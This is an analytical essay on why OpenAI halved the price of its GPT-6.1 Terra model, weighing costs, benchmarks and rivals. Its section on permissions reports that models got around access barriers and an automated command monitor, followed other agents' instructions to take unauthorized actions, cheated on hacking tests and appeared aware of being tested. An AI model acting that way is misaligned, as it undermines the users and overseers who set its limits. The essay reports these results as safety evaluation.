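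OpenAI could therefore have been continuing its own price cuts and responding to competition at the same time. A company can lower its prices step by step because it expects rivals to keep lowering theirs. The July record does count against the narrower claim that a particular Google release caused a particular cut.

### Whether the same explanation covers October

OpenAI's stated reason for the October price was that it made high-volume automation practical. This explains why customers would want a lower price, but not how OpenAI could afford to offer one. EconoTimes and 최 both covered the announcement in some detail, but neither reported any statement that serving costs had fallen again.

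The July explanation may still apply in part. OpenAI wrote then that its efficiency work was continuing and that better models would speed it up. By October, it had had three more months and stronger models for that work. Terra's speed may also reflect efficiency gains. EconoTimes reported that Terra took less than a third as long as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol on the tasks OpenAI tested. A model that finishes sooner often occupies less hardware, although speed also depends on how many customers share each machine.

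But halving the price is a much bigger step than the 20% that OpenAI had backed with a figure. If the company had found a general way to halve its serving costs, it could have lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Terra too. It may have kept that price up to push customers towards the new model, or the new model may cost less to serve because it is smaller or built differently. OpenAI has not published either model's size.

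Friar's post gives a commercial reason for cutting prices that would apply in both months. She argued that when AI becomes cheaper, more work becomes worth giving to it. Wider use then brings in revenue, which pays for research and data centers, and these make the next models better and cheaper to run.

The argument depends on how much extra use a price cut brings. At the new output price, OpenAI has to sell 2.4 times as many output tokens to bring in the same revenue from them. It may have to sell far more to earn the same profit, depending on whether its serving costs also fell. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI spent 40 cents on serving each dollar's worth of the old Terra and kept 60. If it halves the price and its costs stay the same, it keeps 10 cents on the same amount of work and needs six times the volume to earn the same profit. If its costs also halve, it keeps 30 cents and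 needs only twice the volume.

If the new Terra needs less hardware, OpenAI may have had another reason to sell a cheaper model. According to the July engineering post, demand was growing faster than the company's capacity. A general price cut would attract work that OpenAI might struggle to serve, while a low price on Terra alone could draw simple jobs away from Sol and free the machines that run Sol.

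### Whether losses are paying for the low prices

OpenAI loses a great deal of money, so an obvious suspicion is that its investors are paying for its low prices. According to the reported figures collected in Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), third-quarter revenue was $10 billion and the adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. The adjusted figure makes the loss look smaller because it leaves out pay in shares, which came to another $2.6 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

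The quarter ended on 30 September, almost four weeks before the new Terra came out, so none of that loss came from the October price. The quarter did include the July cuts to Terra and Luna and the August and September cuts to Sol. Revenue rose by almost half from the second quarter's $6.7 billion, while adjusted costs rose by about a quarter. The loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09, although the total loss grew by $800 million.

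Lower prices may have contributed to OpenAI's revenue growth. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) listed "aggressive price cuts" among the reasons OpenAI had regained momentum, along with new models and a greater focus on agents. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributed the growth to demand for newer models and business products. If each additional sale had cost OpenAI more than it brought in, rapid growth would have tended to increase the loss per dollar. The improvement is only mild evidence against that, because other costs may have grown more slowly for unrelated reasons.

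OpenAI's revenue figures for the autumn were less encouraging. The company told investors that it had ended September with annualized revenue (current sales projected over a full year) of roughly $50 billion. In December 2026 Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November, although OpenAI described itself as growing rapidly. October and November included the first five weeks of the new Terra. Flat revenue could mean that lower prices were not attracting enough new work. It could equally mean that customers were using much more and paying less for each token, or that subscriptions had weakened while API sales grew.

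The losses and flat revenue don't establish whether OpenAI sells Terra below cost, because both are totals for the whole company. OpenAI's costs include training future models, paying researchers and running ChatGPT for people who pay nothing. Some of those people use Terra, because OpenAI gave free users access to GPT-5.6 Terra in ChatGPT Work and Codex in July. Serving them costs money but brings in no API revenue.

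A company with OpenAI's accounts could make a healthy profit on every token it sells to developers and still lose money overall because of its research spending. Conversely, Anthropic, which had an adjusted operating margin of 15% on revenue of $16.96 billion in the same quarter, could have sold one of its models at a loss. To know whether Terra is profitable, an outsider would need its revenue and the cost of the hardware and electricity used to serve it.

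A weaker form of the suspicion is almost certainly right. Even if Terra's price covers the cost of running the model, OpenAI's customers as a whole do not pay enough to cover the company's research and other spending, and investors make up the difference. Friar wrote that private capital supports OpenAI's growth alongside product revenue. That capital lets OpenAI charge less than it would if sales had to pay for everything, and OpenAI had the same freedom in July as in October.

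## The view that buyers were getting a lesser model

On 26 October, the day of the release, the news site Decrypt called GPT-6.1 Terra a "Half-Good AI Model at Half the Price" in a headline. If that is right, Terra's mediocre quality would be enough to explain its low price, without competition from a rival or a fall in OpenAI's costs.

"Half-good" makes sense only as a comparison with OpenAI's stronger models, Sol and Astra. Decrypt compared the new price with GPT-5.6 Terra's, but the new Terra is clearly better than the old one. Schenck compared Terra with Astra on the same day and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He wrote that Astra was still OpenAI's "performance king", but that the quality of Terra's output was "not much lower" and its cost a small fraction of Astra's.

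### Terra's place in OpenAI's range

Artificial Analysis tested Terra at launch on version 4.3.2 of its Intelligence Index. Its scores for OpenAI's models can be set beside their token prices:

| Model | Score, v4.3 | Price per million tokens (input / output) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | $10 / $50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | $2 / $10 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 48 | $1 / $5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | $2 / $12 |
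| GPT-6 Luna | 38 | $0.10 / $0.50 |

Terra's score is about 70% of the way up from Luna's to Sol's. The result is similar for coding agents, where Artificial Analysis gave Luna 31, Terra 48 and Sol 54. Terra's price is a little less than halfway between the other two.

Each extra dollar adds less to the score as a buyer moves up the range. Sol costs twice as much per token as Terra and scores four points higher, while Astra costs five times as much as Sol and scores one point higher. Someone who thinks Terra is poor value because it falls short of the best model should think the same of Sol, and would struggle to justify Astra for anything but the most difficult work.

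Terra is still a lesser model than Sol, and OpenAI has always presented it that way. Its system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report published with those models, introduced Sol as the company's flagship and Terra as "a capable lower-cost option".

That history is a problem for the idea that Terra's quality explains the price cut. The old Terra scored about five points below the flagship of its day, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the new Terra scores five points below GPT-6 Astra. That gap has hardly changed, but Terra's price went from half of the flagship's in July to a tenth in October.

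The two prices make more sense when Terra is compared only with Sol. Terra was about five points behind Sol in the GPT-5.6 generation and is four behind now, and it launched at half Sol's price both times. Its lower quality can therefore explain why it costs less than Sol, but not why both models became so much cheaper between July and October.

### Why half the score would not mean half as good

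Points on the index are not fractions of ability, so it would also be a mistake to reply to Decrypt that Terra, with 48 points to Sol's 52, is 92% as good as Sol.

One reason is that a score depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose Sol solves 50 of 100 difficult tasks and Terra solves 40. Terra looks 80% as good. If the testers add 100 easy tasks that both models solve, the scores become 75% and 70%, and Terra looks 93% as good, although neither model has changed. Artificial Analysis did the reverse in version 5 by removing physics problems that the leading models could reliably solve.

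The Elo rating used for AA-Briefcase, the test of simulated business projects, causes a different problem. The index converts a rating of 1500 to 0.5 and a rating of 1000 to 0.25, so the lower-rated model gets half the score. But on the usual chess scale, a 500-point gap means that the stronger side should win about 95% of the time. A buyer comparing the two models' documents would almost never prefer the weaker model's work, so half the score understates the difference.

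Small differences can also grow over a long job. If Sol got each step right 99% of the time and Terra 98%, and a single mistake ruined the result, Sol would complete a 68-step job about half the time and Terra about a quarter of the time. Terra would then be half as good. Real agents can often notice and repair their mistakes, which narrows the gap, but Decrypt's description could turn out to be fair for this kind of work.

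At the other extreme, all models perform about equally well on some jobs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for the whole GPT-5.6 family on HealthBench, a public test of how well and how safely models answer health questions, and on a harder version for clinicians. OpenAI adjusts the scores so that models gain nothing from writing longer answers.

| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Professional |
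|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57.0 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 64.7 |

The old Terra tied on the ordinary test with Sol, which cost twice as much at launch, and trailed Astra by only 1.3 points. It trailed Sol by 2.8 points and Astra by seven on the professional version. OpenAI thinks the ordinary test, which is more than a year old, is close to the limit of what it can measure in leading models. Plenty of office work is probably also too easy to show much difference between them. A company that needs a model to sort its incoming mail may get the same result from all three tiers, despite their different prices.

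### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI's best evidence against the view that Terra is a lesser model comes from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional computer tasks. OpenAI reported that at medium reasoning effort, the new Terra scored 15 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Terra and performed about as well as Astra. Medium is not Terra's highest setting, so the result does not depend on letting the model work as long as it can.

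How Terra compares with Astra depends on the kind of task. One task is to turn architectural drawings into a 3D model, and another is to review an animated film shot by shot and write a time-coded log for a restoration team. Both require close attention to images, and OpenAI describes detailed visual reasoning and precise computer use as Terra's strengths, so the tie with Astra is on the kind of work Terra does best. That tie may be the only comparison that matters to a buyer with visual, on-screen work, but the five-point gap on the Intelligence Index is a better guide for a buyer who doesn't yet know what the model will be doing.

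OpenAI also reported that Terra scored 50.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the command-line test, up from 21.5% for its predecessor. Artificial Analysis had put Astra at 59% on the same benchmark. The two organizations may have run the test differently, but if their scores are comparable, the new Terra closed about three-quarters of the gap between the old Terra and Astra.

Even so, OpenAI advised customers to use Sol or Astra for the hardest coding. Terra's coding-agent score, six points below Sol's, supports that advice, but Terra matched Astra on FrontierCode. OpenAI earns more per token from Sol and Astra, so it has a commercial reason to steer demanding customers towards them. It also has a reason to be candid, because a developer who tries Terra on a job too hard for it may blame OpenAI and go elsewhere.

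Whatever its motive for the advice, OpenAI told buyers where Terra falls short in the same announcement as the price. This weakens any suggestion that it was passing off a weaker model as a bargain.

### Errors and guesses

Terra's clearest gain over its predecessor is in accuracy. In OpenAI's test of factual errors at low reasoning effort, the error rate fell from 53.6% to 16.7%.

The improvement is probably largest at low effort. OpenAI found that Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol in factual accuracy was especially large at very low reasoning settings. With more time to work, an older model can catch some of its own mistakes, which leaves less for a newer one to improve. But companies are likely to choose low effort for cheap, high-volume work, so the setting is relevant to Terra's intended customers.

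Neither rate estimates how often Terra gets facts wrong in everyday use. The factual test in the Astra system card uses ChatGPT conversations in which people had flagged an error by an earlier model, and OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in normal use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the system card for GPT-6.1 Terra, has a section on the same kind of test.

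Artificial Analysis used a slightly different measure, how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly. The new Terra guessed 38% of the time and the old one 88%. Suppose each model is asked 100 questions and can answer 40 correctly. The old Terra would give about 53 wrong answers and decline to answer seven questions, while the new one would give about 23 wrong answers and decline 37. The new Terra would give less than half as many wrong answers, though both models would get 40 right.

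Terra's rate was also lower than those of Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two much more expensive models that were both at 50%. However, their figures come from version 5 of the index and may not be fully comparable.

For some buyers, a model that leaves a question unanswered instead of guessing is worth more than one that answers more questions correctly. If Terra can't read the total on an invoice and leaves the field blank, a clerk can fill it in. If it enters a made-up but plausible total, the mistake may go unnoticed until the supplier complains. The test questions cover general knowledge, not documents, so the result is only indirect evidence of how Terra would handle an illegible invoice.

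Because of this improvement, some of Terra's six-point lead over its predecessor may reflect better judgment about when to answer, and not only greater skill. Under version 5's weights, a fall from 88% to 38% adds 2.5 index points on its own. Version 4 had a different mix of tests, so the contribution there may have been larger or smaller.

### The analysts' objections

LeMagIT wrote that Terra offered very good performance for its price "on paper". But analysts it cited thought that the number of available models was causing confusion and that the benchmarks did not closely reflect how businesses use AI.

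OpenAI's range was confusing. In late October a customer could choose among models numbered 5.6, 6 and 6.1, in four tiers, each with several levels of reasoning effort. A higher number or a higher price did not necessarily mean a better model. GPT-6.1 Terra scored lower than GPT-6 Astra, and the old Terra was still on sale for more than the new one.

Some OpenAI customers were getting a lesser model, but they were the ones still using the old Terra, not the ones Decrypt had in mind. A company that hadn't switched because it didn't follow OpenAI's announcements was paying more than double for less accurate output.

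A large choice of models is useful to a buyer who has time to test them. A company could test models on a sample of its own invoices to find the cheapest model and effort setting that handles them correctly. Smaller companies are less likely to do this, and may pick a model by its name or overall ranking.

The complaint about benchmarks applies more to some tests than to others. Few companies need a model to solve research-level physics problems, yet those problems affect Terra's score on the Intelligence Index. Restoring animated films is professional work, but it is uncommon. AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench-AA are closer to ordinary business because they involve long projects and workflows across several applications. Even these tests have fixed instructions and a known way to mark the result, while an office has outdated files, unusual software and colleagues who disagree about what they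 want.

OpenAI has run one test that deals with this kind of mess directly. It placed models in realistic versions of workplace software, including email, messaging, project management and sales tools. It then gave them ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, and counted how often they did something they should not have done, such as making an unauthorized payment or disclosing private data. Every task could be completed safely. OpenAI published results for the previous generation and for Astra:

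| Rate of unwanted outcomes | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds, without a confirmation policy | 19.7% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| All kinds, with the policy | 7.2% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions, without the policy | 33.5% | 24.6% | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorized transactions, with the policy | 5.3% | 4.6% | 7.4% | 4.3% |

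The confirmation policy is a set of instructions about when the model must ask the user for approval, such as before a purchase. OpenAI gives it to the model by default. With the policy in place, the old Terra's rate of unauthorized transactions fell by about four-fifths.

The old Terra also caused fewer unwanted outcomes than the old Sol, with or without the policy, even though Sol was more capable and expensive. These figures can't be applied to the new Terra, but they are a good reason not to assume that a cheaper tier is worse at everything.

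### How often Terra exceeded its permissions

Terra's own safety results are more mixed. Wheatley reported that in nearly 30% of simulated runs, Terra went against restrictions and tried to complete its task by an unauthorized method. It also took unauthorized actions in 13.75% of cases after encountering messages from other AI agents. Wheatley saw this as a sign that Terra had become slightly less safe as it became more capable.

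The two figures seem to match two tests that OpenAI described when it released Astra. In the first, a model in a professional setting has just run into a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. The model fails if it looks for another way to do what the barrier was meant to prevent. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

The second test gives an agent a browsing task but no internet connection. The agent can reach only a simulated message board, where other agents appear to have left instructions to disclose private information, promise future favors or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52% of runs. Astra looked at the board and interacted with it in 27% of runs, but never followed the instructions.

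If these are the right tests, Terra did much better than the previous generation's flagship and worse than the current one, Astra. This gives some support to the view that Terra's buyers were getting a lesser model. The gap between 0% and 13.75% on the message-board test is harder to dismiss than a few points on the Intelligence Index, especially for a company that plans to let Terra work among other agents without close supervision. The results do not support the idea of a trade-off between ability and safety, since Astra is more capable than Terra and had lower failure rates on both tests.

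The comparison is rough, however. OpenAI revised some of its alignment tests on 22 September, between the releases of Astra and Terra, so the later figures may come from harder or easier versions. The old Terra was also more careful than GPT-5.6 Sol in the workplace test, so Sol is an imperfect stand-in for it, and the new Terra could have improved much less on its predecessor than on Sol.

The rates are also weak evidence of how often Terra would overstep in normal work. OpenAI designed the message-board test to provoke bad behavior and revised it repeatedly for that purpose. The test with barriers mostly involves low-stakes situations, and OpenAI runs it without the additional safeguards that would probably stop many of the attempts in a real product.

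A model's failure rate can vary widely with the restriction it meets. OpenAI also tested what happens when Auto-review, a second model that checks risky commands in Codex, blocks an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, usually by trying a similar command again. In a set of very difficult hacking exercises, it cheated by attacking part of the test system in 55.4% of runs. Astra did neither. A figure such as "nearly 30%" therefore applies to one kind of situation and isn't Terra's general rate of disobedience.

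The failure rates may, however, understate how often Terra would fail in real use. Wheatley noted that OpenAI's researchers had found evidence that Terra understood it was being tested, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it. OpenAI had mentioned the same problem with Astra, and warned that even no failures in its tests would not prove a model reliable elsewhere.

### The cybersecurity rating

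OpenAI's cybersecurity rating for GPT-6.1 Terra doesn't fit well with the description "half-good". In iNews24, 최 reported that OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability "Critical". Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, in September. OpenAI says a model at that level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It had rated GPT-5.6 Terra one level lower, at "High".

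The rating measures danger rather than general usefulness, and each level covers a wide range of ability, so the shared rating doesn't show that Terra is as capable as Astra. OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models "High", including Luna, which cost a fifth as much as Sol at launch. But a model that reaches the same level as OpenAI's flagship in a field as technical as cybersecurity can do more than simple form-filling.

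A high rating can also make a model more expensive to offer. For Astra, OpenAI added a system that monitors for misaligned behavior whenever the model uses tools for an outside customer, and said the system took significant computing power. If OpenAI monitors Terra the same way, it has to pay for the monitoring out of a token price one-tenth of Astra's.

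## Whether Google's models prompted the price cut

If Terra's lower quality does not explain the price cut, the remaining explanations are OpenAI's own plans and pressure from Google. The dates partly distinguish between them.

### Carbon and the order of events

Terra's price was public two days before Google announced Carbon and a day before Artificial Analysis released the version of the index that Carbon topped. The price therefore can't have been a reply to Carbon's launch or ranking, although PYMNTS used the word "answered".

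OpenAI could still have expected Carbon, since it could tell without a leak that Google was working on a stronger model. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported on 3 September that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had promised a flagship called Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, and that Google's website still listed it as "coming soon". After Argon came out, OpenAI could reasonably have guessed that a stronger model would follow. It could also have guessed the price, because Google gave Carbon the same introductory rates as Argon.

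It is easier to guess that a model is coming than to guess when it will arrive or how good it will be. *Gemini 4 Carbon正式发布，哈基米重回世界第一* (2026), a long account of the launch on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, mentions no earlier leak of Carbon's scores or release date. It also says that Google gave ordinary developers and consumers no date for access, and that some users of the programmers' forum Hacker News were tired of Google announcing models they couldn't use.

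Google's plans could have affected Terra's launch date more easily than its price. OpenAI may have released Terra on a Monday to get press coverage before Google did. But AI companies were releasing models so often that almost any price cut that autumn would have fallen within days of a competitor's announcement, so the two-day gap is weak evidence even that Google influenced the date. In mid-October, PYMNTS's *Meta Raises Its AI Game as Google Opens Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) covered major releases from Meta and Google in the same week, along with smaller ones from Microsoft, Cloudflare and others.

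### Argon and the prices set in September

Google announced Argon 26 days before OpenAI launched Terra, but did not make Argon publicly available until 13 October. Those 26 days were too short for OpenAI to develop a model in response, but it could have changed Terra's price.

Anthropic made a price cut in October that looks very much like a quick reply to its rivals, even without a statement from the company. In *GPT-6.1 Terra vs Sonnet 5.5 vs Sol*, a comparison of the mid-priced models, the cloud engineer Aleinikov (2026) notes that Anthropic cut the price of cached input on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was already on sale, to $0.10 on 7 October. That is 95% below Sonnet's normal input price, the same discount that OpenAI had introduced on GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and Google on Argon a day later.

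Terra's price is not evidence that Google prompted the cut. OpenAI charged exactly half of Sol's price for input, cached input and output, the same ratio it used when it launched the previous Terra, and Sol's prices were public before Google announced Argon. If Argon had pushed OpenAI to charge less than it planned, at least one of Terra's rates should have been less than half of Sol's.

The old Terra also needed replacing for reasons unrelated to Google. In July, Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found that for every effort setting of Terra, some setting of Sol or Luna scored higher for no more money or scored the same for less. OpenAI's price cuts at the end of that month made Terra an even worse value compared with Luna, whose price fell much further.

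By the end of September, there was almost no reason to choose GPT-5.6 Terra over GPT-6.1 Sol. Sol scored ten points higher on version 4.3 of the index and cost $0.72 per task, about half the $1.40 that Artificial Analysis measured for Terra. Artificial Analysis later reported that Sol's scores on that version varied by only ten points between its weakest and strongest effort settings, so Sol at its weakest was about as good as the old Terra at its best. OpenAI would have had to replace Terra or cut its price even if Google had released nothing.

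The question is then whether Google prompted OpenAI to halve Sol's price on 22 September. Google did not look like much of a threat at the time. Fortune reported at the start of that month that Google's best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was tenth on the index, and that Google had discarded versions of its flagship because they improved too little on Flash. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote "gemini who?" on X just after his company's Muse Spark 1.3 passed all of Google's models. OpenAI may have known more than the press did, but the public record gave it little reason to fear Google's best models when it set Sol's price, which Terra's later followed.

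OpenAI's price cuts began two months before Argon, but Google was already competing on price by then. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* pointed out that Google had introduced two cheaper models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, just over a week before OpenAI's July cuts.

Even then, reporters mostly named other rivals. Tom's Hardware thought all the large companies were reacting to two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4 Flash. The Wall Street Journal, in the earliest report of OpenAI's thinking, said the company was considering drastic cuts to its token prices to avoid losing business customers to Anthropic, according to Sherwood News' *Welcome to the OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google price wars*.

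The dates could also support the claim that Google was responding to OpenAI. OpenAI began charging $2 and $10 for Sol on 22 September, and Google introduced Argon at the same rates eight days later. There is no evidence that Google copied Sol's price, but the case for it is no weaker than PYMNTS's case that OpenAI was responding to Google.

### Rivals at Terra's price

Carbon can do the kind of work OpenAI had in mind for Terra. When Carbon went on general sale in November, Franzen noted that it still led a benchmark of tasks across business applications. But even at half price, Carbon cost twice as much per token as Terra, and a developer who wants to process invoices cheaply would first compare Terra with models closer to its price.

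Most of the rivals' prices in the table come from a list Franzen published on 10 November, two weeks after Terra's launch. The scores come from two versions of the index, so only scores from the same version can be compared.

| Model | Maker | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | $2 / $10 | 56 (v4.3) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | OpenAI | $1 / $5 | 48 (v4.3) |
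| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | $2 / $12 | 42 (v4.3) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | $0.75 / $3.75 until 31 December | 41 (v4.3) |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | $1.25 / $4.25 | Above Gemini 3.8 Flash in September |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | $0.10 / $0.50 for prompts up to 100,000 tokens | 36 (v5) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | $0.15 / $0.60 off-peak, double at peak hours | 32 (v5) |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI | $1.40 / $4.40 | 32 (v5) |

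Sonnet 5.5 is a stronger model than Terra, but at max effort it cost $5.46 per task on version 4.3, about 14 times as much as Terra, according to Aleinikov. It has the same token prices as Sol, so it competes more naturally with Sol than with Terra.

Google's closest competitor to Terra is Gemini 3.8 Flash. It scored almost as high as the old Terra on the index, while its input cost three-eighths as much and its output less than a third as much. The new Terra still costs a third more per token than Gemini 3.8 Flash but scores seven points higher, so OpenAI competed on quality as much as on price.

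Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 is the closest to Terra in price. Terra is cheaper for input and more expensive for output, so without caching it costs less when a job produces fewer than one output token for every three input tokens. Extracting a few details from a long invoice is one such job. Muse Spark was much cheaper than the old Terra for both input and output, which gave OpenAI a reason to cut the price that did not involve Google.

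The strongest pressure came from the Chinese company Z.AI, whose small model, GLM-5.3-Flash, matched the old Terra's 42 points for $0.25 per task. The old Terra cost 5.6 times as much. On the same version of the index, the new Terra cost $0.40 per task, 1.6 times as much as Z.AI's model, and scored six points higher. The price cut therefore looks more like a response to Z.AI than to Google's Carbon.

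OpenAI also had reason to worry about losing customers to Chinese companies. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported in August that customers from Silicon Valley to Europe were switching to cheaper models from companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek because of rising bills.

Chinese models also looked stronger on the day OpenAI launched Terra than they did a day later. On version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader. On version 5, which relies much more on private tests, the gap was 12 points. That gap is based on Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46 but could not yet be downloaded. Moonshot had promised to release the weights by 4 November, according to 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. The best model whose weights were already out scored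 32.

杨 also gives results for FrontierCode, the test of changes to open-source software. Terra scored 42%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 28%, Argon 25.7% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 25.5%. These results make both the Chinese models and Argon look weaker as rivals to Terra. Even during the promotion, a developer who wanted a coding model had little reason to pay Google twice Terra's token price for Argon.

Some of Terra's work may not need a model that writes text. Microsoft and Cloudflare both released "decision models" in October, which instead choose from a fixed set of options. Such models are well suited to sorting incoming mail into categories. Microsoft said its model cost 200 times less than GPT-6 Sol in one internal test, a gap too large for any plausible cut to Terra's price to close.

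AI companies appear to watch each other's prices closely. Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and the discounted Argon and Carbon all cost $2 and $10. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 both cost $0.10 and $0.50, at least for shorter prompts. A preference for round numbers may explain some of these matches, but chance is unlikely to explain all of them. Terra's price falls between the two groups, and no rival in the table matches it.

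### Prices and rankings after 29 October

Carbon held first place on the index for less than two weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it had taken the lead by the time Google put Carbon on general sale the next day. Ordinary customers therefore could not buy Carbon while it ranked first. Fable's token prices, $8 for input and $40 for output, were four times Carbon's introductory prices.

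On 18 November Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, at $3 and $15. Neon's tokens cost 50% more than Carbon's did that day, although the headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* (2026) suggests another price cut. Neon was cheaper only than Carbon's standard price, which was due to apply from December.

Neon did save its users money in another way. Artificial Analysis found that, at high effort, it matched Carbon's score for less than half of Carbon's standard cost per task. That was less than the $3.88 per task that Carbon cost during its half-price promotion, so customers who moved to Neon could keep Carbon's level of performance after November without paying more. Google was clearly still competing on price, but among the most capable models. At its highest setting, Neon cost $6.44 per task, nearly seven times as much as Terra.

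Gemini 4 Hydrogen was the Google model closest to Terra in price. Willison (2026), who complained on his blog that Gemini 4 pricing was confusing, wrote that Hydrogen cost three-quarters of the discounted price of Argon and Carbon, which works out at $1.50 and $7.50. He added that it would cost a quarter as much as those models once their prices doubled on 1 December. Hydrogen would then cost $1 and $5, the same as Terra, which would be the best sign yet of direct competition between the two companies. But both fractions can be right only if Google also lowered Hydrogen's own price, so one of them may be a mistake.

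In its next release, on 17 November, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol but no new Terra. According to Artificial Analysis, these models made up most of the cost-performance frontier. OpenAI promoted Astra, as it had Terra, by comparing it with an Anthropic model, saying that Astra beat Fable 5.2 on legal tasks at a sixth of the cost.

Meta added a low-priced model, Muse Ember, which cost $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens. This was the same as Luna and Haiku 5.5 and a tenth of Terra's price. In November Artificial Analysis gave Ember 36 points on version 5, the score Haiku 5.5 had received in October. Ember was a more serious threat to Terra than Neon was for simple, high-volume work, although OpenAI already had Luna to compete with it.

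With the possible exception of Hydrogen, the notable launches in November were priced at three or more times Terra's price, or at a tenth of it. If October's cut had started a price war between OpenAI and Google over Terra's customers, there should have been more cuts close to $1 and $5 that month.

### Falling costs and replies to rivals

AI companies can all cut prices in the same season without reacting to each other. They run similar models on similar hardware, and when one company finds a way to run its models more cheaply, others soon have an equivalent. In August PYMNTS itself compared the fall in AI prices to that of broadband, which became cheaper as infrastructure improved and competition grew.

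Halving the price was also a common step in 2026. In the summer, Anthropic advertised Claude Opus 5 as offering "frontier intelligence" at half the price of Fable 5, its most capable model. OpenAI halved Sol's price in September and Terra's in October. Each company used a newer model to offer nearly its previous best for much less, and the timing depended on when that model was ready.

Lower costs make a price cut possible, but a company with no competitors could keep the savings as profit. OpenAI passed some of them on because its customers could switch to competitors, including Google. In that broad sense, PYMNTS was right to connect the two companies. But the same reasoning applies to Anthropic, Meta, Z.AI and DeepSeek, and it would have applied even if Google had never released Argon or Carbon.

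OpenAI's own statements support the broad version of the claim. When the company cut its prices in July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X: "We want to offer the best price/intelligence tradeoff at every level." *OpenAI slashes GPT-5.6 prices as tech giants wage war*, which quotes the post, describes the cuts as part of a price war with large technology companies and open-source rivals. "Best" implies a comparison with other companies, so Altman was acknowledging competition, though he didn't name any competitors.

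The phrase "at every level" may be just as relevant to October. By then the old Terra fell short of that aim, because it was worse value than both Z.AI's model and OpenAI's own Sol. OpenAI did not mention a rival when it gave its reason for the new price. Google presented its half-price rates as a launch offer.

Dated internal records would show whether Google directly influenced the price. If a plan from before 30 September already priced Terra at $1 and $5, Argon did not cause the price. If an earlier plan had a higher price and someone at OpenAI lowered it in October, citing Gemini, PYMNTS would be right in substance, although it named the wrong model. Sales records could also help, particularly reports of business customers who left for Google and which models they chose.

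Some of that evidence may exist outside OpenAI. The cloud companies that resell its models presumably need to know a price before launch day, and their copies of the price notices would be dated. Sherwood News described OpenAI in June as soon to go public, but listing documents usually discuss competition in general terms and would be unlikely to explain a single model's price. A lawsuit that forced OpenAI to disclose its pricing discussions would be more informative.

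## Whether half the price per token means half the cost

Wheatley wrote in SiliconANGLE that Terra "costs around 50% less" than its predecessor. Aleinikov titled a comparison of Terra with Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 "Half the Price per Token Is Not Half the Bill". In independent tests at maximum effort, Terra cost well under half as much as its predecessor and a little more than half as much as Sol.

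### How the bill adds up

OpenAI gives its Enterprise customers a formula for the cost of a request:

Cost = (input tokens × input rate) + (cached input tokens × cached rate) + (output tokens × output rate)

API developers also pay to write material to the cache, a fee the following example leaves out. Suppose an agent reads 20,000 new tokens and 80,000 cached ones, then writes 2,000:

| Part of the job | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6.1 Terra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
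|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 new input tokens | 4.0 cents | 2.0 cents | 4.0 cents |
| 80,000 cached input tokens | 1.6 cents | 0.4 cents | 0.8 cents |
| 2,000 output tokens | 2.4 cents | 1.0 cent | 2.0 cents |
| **Total** | **8.0 cents** | **3.4 cents** | **6.8 cents** |

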